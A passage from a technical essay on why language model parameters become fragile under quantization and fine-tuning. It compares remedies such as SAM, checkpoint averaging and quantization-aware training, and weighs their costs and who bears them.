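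The SmolLM3 results don't settle the question either, although the model was trained on more than 3,000 tokens per parameter before its learning rate fell. Its flat line shows that additional data did little further damage while the rate was high. But more data might still make the later decay more harmful. Nobody has tested this by lowering SmolLM3's learning rate at several much earlier points.

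Data and the schedule probably both matter, and the schedule usually matters more. The 2024 formulas describe real increases in damage but probably overstate how much of the increase is due to data, so they are a poor basis for predicting that quantization will stop working as datasets grow.

### How much of the damage is avoidable?

Lowering the learning rate can make the base model both better and more fragile, but the evidence suggests that developers can often avoid much of the damage with little or no loss in the base model's quality.

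One way to make parameters less fragile is to train at a higher peak learning rate. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues compared runs at rates of 0.001 and 0.003 that reached similar loss, and found that rounding did less damage at the higher rate. Rounding moved the parameters further in the high-rate models, but the loss rose less because the loss landscape around them was flatter. Beyond some point, a higher rate hurts the base model, though in experiments by Watts and colleagues, rounding damage kept falling even at ten times the best rate for the base model.

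Averaging the parameters of several checkpoints can also make a model more robust to rounding. Before rounding, an average of checkpoints from a 160-million-parameter model trained at a constant learning rate did worse than the versions trained with learning rate decay, but after 3-bit rounding it did better than all of them. For OLMo-1B, averaging checkpoints improved on the final model both before and after rounding.

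A developer could also leave out learning rate decay. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and found that they did better after fine-tuning than models trained with decay. But decay can still produce a better final model even if it increases rounding damage. For example, if decay lowers the loss by 0.10 and increases rounding damage by 0.04, the loss after rounding is still 0.06 lower.

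The developer who fine-tunes a model also affects how much it forgets. Normally, training switches abruptly from general text to a narrow set of examples. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, made the switch gradual by minimising

(1 − α) × pretraining loss + α × fine-tuning loss

and raising α steadily from 0 to 1 at the start of fine-tuning. They tried this on OLMo-1B checkpoints, the setting in which Springer and colleagues had found catastrophic overtraining. With an abrupt switch, results got worse as the amount of pretraining increased, as before. With a gradual switch, they held steady or improved, and the best result on one of the two datasets came from the checkpoint with the most pretraining. Mixing in a fixed share of pretraining data throughout fine-tuning also helped.

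Patil and colleagues therefore show that a fragile model doesn't have to perform badly. Their method requires the pretraining data or something similar, which a company that downloads an open-weight model may not have. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a remedy for the original developer, which is to mix some post-training data into pretraining. In all four training pipelines it tested, models trained this way kept more of what they had learned when they were fine-tuned again.

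Developers can also train a model with fewer bits from the start. Kumar and colleagues found that later rounding did less damage to models trained at lower precision. A model that runs at the same precision it was trained at needs no further rounding. This works only if the developer knows in advance how people will run the model, and very low precision makes the training itself less effective.

### The most capable models

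These studies provide little evidence about how fragile the leading models are. The controlled experiments on when to lower the learning rate used models with 160 million parameters, and the largest test of SAM used a model with one billion. The evidence from models with up to 32 billion parameters comes from training runs that other teams had designed for their own purposes. The developers of the most capable models may also have changed their learning rate schedules or used averaging, possibly for reasons unrelated to robustness.

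Their training differs in other ways that could matter. Many current models are mixtures of experts, while the experiments above mostly used models that use every parameter for every token. Leading developers also do far more reinforcement learning, and both Springer and colleagues and Watts and colleagues left its effects to later work. SmolLM3's fragility changed unevenly during post-training, which suggests that a base model's fragility may not reliably predict the finished model's.

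Larger models might be less fragile, since those in the 2024 studies were damaged less when trained on the same amount of data. But the most capable companies also sell small, cheap models, which are the most likely to have very high ratios of data to parameters. Outsiders can't test those either without the parameters. To find out how much of the fragility came from learning rate decay, they would also need checkpoints from before the decay began. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues could study this in large models only because several open projects had published such checkpoints.

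## Do developers gain from making parameters more robust?

A company that runs its own model pays for every token the model produces, and rounding the parameters is one of the simplest ways to reduce that cost. Cost measures therefore give developers a reason to make parameters robust to rounding, even though other common ways of improving scores seem to make parameters less robust.

### What fewer bits save

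Rounding speeds up text generation mainly because the chip has fewer bits to load from memory. For a model with 12 billion active parameters, the chip loads 24 gigabytes for each token at 16 bits per parameter, but only about 7 gigabytes at 4.8 bits. The saving per user is smaller when a chip serves many people at once, because they share each load.

Recent chips also do arithmetic faster on numbers with fewer bits. According to NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), the company's GB200 chip multiplies 4-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones. It multiplies both 6-bit and 8-bit numbers only twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so a model that needs 6 bits calculates no faster than one that needs 8.

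In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA measured the combined effect on a model with 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. In agent sessions of 20 turns, the 4-bit version produced 2.43 times as many tokens per chip as the 16-bit version, while giving each user at least 50 tokens a second. If the chips cost the same to run, each token costs 59% less.

Cost-of-pass is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success, so a saving this large would outweigh a large drop in the success rate. On SWE-Bench Pro, rounding lowered the model's success rate from 51.8% to 51.3%, so the cost per solved task would fall by about 58%. The 4-bit version would cost more per solved task only if its success rate fell below about 21%. Cost-of-pass therefore gives developers a strong reason to make a model that works at 4 bits, but a much weaker one to remove the last of the damage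 from rounding.

### Training with the rounding included

In NVIDIA's 4-bit format, NVFP4, each stored number is 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, with a plus or minus sign. Each group of 16 parameters shares a scale, and multiplying a stored number by the scale gives the approximate parameter. If the largest parameter in a group is 0.9, the scale is about 0.9 / 6 = 0.15, and a parameter of 0.35 becomes 2 × 0.15 = 0.30. But if the largest is 9, the scale is 1.5 and the same parameter becomes 0. Each scale takes 8 bits, so the format uses 4.5 bits per parameter. A rival format, MXFP4, uses one coarser scale for every 32 parameters and takes 4.25 bits per parameter.

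Quantization-aware training lets a model adjust to this rounding before anyone uses it. DeepSeek describes its version in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026):

1. The training software keeps a precise 32-bit copy of each parameter.
2. At every step, it rounds the parameters to 4 bits and runs the model with the rounded values.
3. It measures the loss and works out how changing each rounded value would affect it.
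4. It applies the resulting update to the precise copy, as if no rounding had taken place.
5. After training, the developer releases the rounded parameters.

The fourth step is a deliberate approximation. A tiny change to a parameter usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the true slope of the loss is almost always zero and training can't use it to adjust the parameter.

The precise copy lets small updates add up. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart, a parameter is 0.437, and each update adds 0.008. The model uses 0.4 at first. After two updates the precise value is 0.453, so the model uses 0.5. If the software kept only the rounded value, it would add 0.008 to 0.4 and round back to 0.4 every time.

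DeepSeek applied this method during post-training, mainly to the experts, which take up much of the memory. During reinforcement learning, the model generated its practice attempts with real 4-bit parameters, which made generation cheaper and ensured that the model behaved in training as it would for users. The savings come from memory rather than faster arithmetic, because DeepSeek combines 4-bit parameters with 8-bit inputs, which current chips process no faster than 8-bit parameters with 8-bit inputs.

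### Models released at low precision

OpenAI post-trained its gpt-oss models with their experts in the MXFP4 format. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the larger model's size as 60.8 GiB, or about 65 gigabytes, so it fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits, its 117 billion parameters would take up 234 gigabytes and need at least three such chips. The smaller model runs in 16 gigabytes. *MobileMoE* (2026) uses quantization-aware training as the last of four training stages to fit models into a phone's memory.

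When a developer does the final training at low precision, there may be no finished 16-bit version to compare against, so the loss in quality is hard to judge. Nemotron 3.5 Super does have a finished 16-bit version, and its released 4-bit version kept a median of 99.62% of the 16-bit score across a broad set of benchmarks. The largest drop was 3.15 points, on the multilingual test MMLU-ProX. On GDPval, a test of professional work, the score rose by 5.76 points. Rounding is unlikely to have caused a gain that large, so some of it is probably noise, and some of the other differences may be too.

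Rounding can also increase a model's output, which offsets part of the saving. Nemotron 3.5 Super's total output grew by only 0.44%, but that figure excludes unfinished runs on Terminal-Bench, some of which reached about 700,000 tokens. Including them raises the figure to 2.99%.

NVIDIA first rounded the finished model, then trained the rounded copy to match the original's token probabilities. This training method is called quantization-aware distillation. The rounding took about 27 chip-hours for each version, while every 100 rounds of distillation took 1,024 chip-hours. The table shows the median share of the 16-bit score that three versions kept in NVIDIA's final comparison.

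| Average bits per parameter | Rounding only | 200 rounds of distillation | 300 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 | 100.00% | 99.14% | 99.57% |
| 4.82 | 98.98% | 100.12% | 99.71% |
| 4.9 | 99.75% | 98.56% | 99.73% |

Distillation clearly helped only the middle version, though in an earlier test on an unfinished model it raised the share from 97.68% to 99.18%. Running 200 rounds of distillation takes about 75 times as much compute as rounding. That is still little compared with training the model, but this table is weak evidence that the rounds are necessary.

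Developers can also work around fragile parts of a model without making them any tougher. NVIDIA's software estimates the damage Sᵢ(q) from storing part i in format q, then chooses the formats that minimise

Σ Sᵢ(qᵢ), subject to a limit on the average number of bits

The layer that turns the model's internal state into token scores accounted for nearly half of the estimated damage at 4 bits. Giving that layer more bits adds little to the model's size, because most of the parameters are in the experts.

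### Pretraining in 4 bits

NVIDIA trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, using 4-bit arithmetic for most of pretraining, and compared it with an 8-bit version. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher for most of the run, but the gap widened to slightly more than 1.5% as the learning rate fell. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult knowledge questions (62.58% for the 4-bit model and 62.62% for the 8-bit one), but the 4-bit model did worse on code (56.67% and 59.52%). NVIDIA suspects that noise explains part of the coding gap.

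NVIDIA kept 16% of the model's linear layers at 16 bits, along with other sensitive parts, because training failed when every linear layer used 4 bits.

Larger models seem to lose less from low-precision training. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a gap of under 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% for one with 8 billion. For the much larger model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the gap averaged less than 0.4%. NVIDIA estimated this last figure by switching copies of the model to 16 bits at three points and training each for another 74 billion tokens, rather than training a second full-size model in 16 bits from the start.

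A lower loss may not be worth the extra cost. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA tried switching from 4-bit to 8-bit precision shortly before the learning rate fell. The loss improved but benchmark accuracy didn't, so the team kept the 4-bit version. A laboratory that judged only by loss might have chosen the more expensive 8-bit version.

### Tolerance of rounding or general robustness?

Quantization-aware training minimises L(Q(θ)), the loss after rounding the parameters θ with rule Q. Sharpness-Aware Minimization (SAM) instead trains for parameters whose loss stays low after any small change.

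A model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Suppose the loss from one parameter is 50(x − 0.4)² and 0.4 is an allowed value. A parameter of 0.437 rounds to 0.4, so rounding brings the loss to zero, however steep the loss curve is. But if fine-tuning or noise then moves the parameter to 0.45, the loss rises by 0.125.

In practice, quantization-aware training might still favour flatter valleys. A parameter near the boundary between two allowed values can keep switching between them during training, so the model has to work with either value. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable* (2025), which studies models that link images and text, makes a similar argument.

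Experiments on image models provide some support. *QGen* (2024) found that quantized networks had flatter loss than full-precision ones on three image datasets, after correcting for differences in parameter size. Without that correction, the quantized networks could appear sharper.

*Smaller = Weaker?* (2025) added random noise to the parameters of code-writing language models and their quantized versions. The quantized versions usually coped better, although the original CodeGen-2B did better than its quantized copy. For DeepSeek's models, the advantage appeared only at high noise levels. Part of the advantage could come from the quantized format. If software rounds a parameter again after adding a little noise, the parameter often returns to the same allowed value. That would protect a model from random noise but not from fine-tuning, which changes many parameters in directions that affect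 the output.

In NVIDIA's pretraining experiment, a 12-billion-parameter model ran mostly on rounded parameters during training, but NVIDIA tested it at 16 bits. This switch changed the parameters by about as much as rounding would, yet the scores stayed close to those of the 8-bit model. The result shows that this model tolerated rounding errors in NVIDIA's own format, but it doesn't show whether the model would tolerate other changes.

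*GSQ* (2026) tested a larger change on Kimi-K2.5, a model with a trillion parameters that its developer, Moonshot AI, released in a 4-bit format. Cutting most of the expert parameters to 2 bits left maths and coding scores close to the original or slightly higher, but the model did worse on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond. The method chose the rounded values using sample text that was mostly maths and code. The result therefore depends heavily on careful rounding, and it doesn't show that the model would still perform well if its 4-bit parameters were changed randomly by the same amount.

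A better test would be to post-train one pretrained model with and without quantization-aware training, then fine-tune both versions on the same new task. If the quantization-aware version kept more of its earlier abilities, developers would be gaining some general robustness as a side effect of training for cheaper inference. Without such evidence, it is safer to assume that developers have gained only tolerance of rounding to one format. The distinction matters to customers because a company that fine-tunes a 4-bit model at higher precision has to round it again or give up the savings.

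### What broader remedies cost

SAM protects against more kinds of change, but using it throughout pretraining roughly doubles the computation. Watts and colleagues showed that a developer can get much of the benefit by using it only while the learning rate falls. In their small models, this was the last 10% of training and added about 10% to the computation. In their one-billion-parameter model, SAM reduced the damage from 4-bit rounding by 40% while adding only about 1.2% to the computation.

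*Scaling Laws for Precision* gives a formula in which removing one bit per parameter multiplies the damage by 5.4. By this rough measure, if SAM cuts the damage to 60% of what it was, a developer can remove about 0.3 bits per parameter, or 7.5% of a 4-bit model, before the damage returns to its old level. If inference costs fall in proportion to the number of bits, SAM pays for itself when inference costs more than the amounts below.

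| When the developer uses SAM | Extra training cost | Inference bill needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 100% | 13 times the training bill |
| Last 10% | 10% | 1.3 times the training bill |
| 50 billion tokens after 4 trillion | 1.2% | 0.16 times the training bill |

These figures assume that every schedule gives the same 40% reduction, although SAM may give a larger one when used throughout training. They also depend on a formula fitted to small models and leave out any benefit for fine-tuning. Still, the first and last rows differ enough to suggest that SAM makes financial sense mainly as a short final stage.

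A sharpness-aware version of Muon had a much smaller effect. Muon is an optimizer, a rule that turns information about the loss into parameter updates, and is now common in language model training. Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, continued training the 70-million-parameter Pythia model from its released weights, then rounded those weights to 4 bits. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

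| Method | Perplexity before rounding | Perplexity after rounding | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 33.60 | 37.28 | 10.96% |
| Sharpness-aware, two calculations per step | 33.65 | 37.08 | 10.20% |
| Sharpness-aware, one calculation per step | 33.66 | 37.21 | 10.55% |

The first sharpness-aware method works much like SAM. The second saves time by reusing information from the previous step to choose the harmful change. On nanoGPT, a model with 124 million parameters, the first method took 2.4 to 2.9 times as long as Muon, and the second took 3% longer than Muon.

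The reduction from 10.96% to 10.20% corresponds to only about 0.04 bits per parameter by the same formula. On nanoGPT, all the Muon-based methods ended with almost the same perplexity after rounding, from 23.85 to 23.87. Rounding increased perplexity less for the two-calculation method only because its model was slightly worse before rounding. Geetika and colleagues trained each Pythia model on less than 0.4 billion extra tokens, compared with 50 billion in the larger SAM experiment, so a longer run might help more.

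Other remedies need little extra computation. Shortening the learning rate decay needs none, but it can leave the base model with a higher loss. Averaging checkpoints requires storage and some testing. Hugging Face's released SmolLM3 is a weighted average of its final post-training checkpoint (90%) and an earlier one (10%), and Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that 3-bit rounding damaged this average less than either checkpoint alone. They also found that stronger weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, reduced rounding damage in models with similar loss, though less than a higher learning rate did.

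### Analog chips need tolerance of noise

Developers who use digital chips have little reason to make parameters robust to random noise. Once a developer has rounded a parameter, the chip stores that value exactly, barring rare hardware faults. The developer can test the rounded model and know that every customer will receive the same parameters.

An analog chip can instead store each parameter as an electrical conductance, a measure of how easily current flows. If Vⱼ is the voltage that represents an input and Gⱼ is the conductance, the current through each device is GⱼVⱼ. The currents add up in a shared wire:

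I = Σ GⱼVⱼ

The chip does the multiplication and addition that a neural network needs without moving the parameters out of memory, so it could avoid much of the memory traffic that makes inference expensive. But manufacturers can't set each conductance exactly, and conductances can drift over time. Two chips holding the same model will have different errors, so the developer can't tune the model to one fixed set of rounded values.

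In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Büchel and colleagues at IBM adapted two existing language models, Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.2 1B, for analog hardware by training them with noise added to their parameters. With analog noise, the adapted models performed about as well as versions with 4-bit parameters and 8-bit inputs did without noise. Training with noise also made these models more tolerant of rounding, so developers could round them for digital chips. But almost all language models run on digital chips today, so few developers have a commercial reason to adapt models for analog hardware.

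### Who pays and who benefits?

The table compares the main choices. The entries for robustness come mostly from small models, and "running cost" means the cost of inference.

| Choice | Base score | Running cost | Robustness | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on more data | Can match a larger model | Lower | Probably lower | Developer pays for training; users who modify the model bear any damage |
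| Full learning rate decay | Higher | Same | Lower | Users who modify the model |
| Short learning rate decay | Slightly lower | Same | Higher | Developer, through weaker launch scores |
| Averaging checkpoints | Varies | Same | Higher under rounding | Developer, for storage and testing |
| SAM for the whole run | Similar or slightly lower | Same | Higher under rounding, noise and most fine-tuning | Developer, for about twice the training |
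| SAM in the last stage | Slightly lower in the largest test | Same | Higher under rounding and most fine-tuning | Developer, for about 1–10% more training |
| Quantization-aware training | Usually similar | Much lower | Higher for the chosen format, uncertain otherwise | Developer for training; users who fine-tune must round again |
| More bits for sensitive layers | Closer to the original | Slightly higher | Unchanged, but rounding does less damage | Whoever runs the model |
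| Training for analog noise | Lower | Potentially much lower on analog chips | Higher under noise and rounding | Developer |

A company that sells access to its own model pays for quantization-aware training and keeps the savings, at least until competition lowers prices. A cost target like ARIA's would also reward the savings. When a model is open-weight, the other companies that run it get most of the benefit. They also bear the damage if fine-tuning makes the model forget, and launch tables usually don't show this forgetting. The original developer still has some reason to care about forgetting, because it has to post-train its own base model, but it can check the result and adjust its training until that one model works.

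NVIDIA's position is different because it sells chips. If open models work well in 4-bit formats, its newest chips become more attractive, even when other companies run the models. This may help explain why it publishes its training methods in such detail. It has less reason to pay for protection against fine-tuning damage, because that protection would not make its chips faster.
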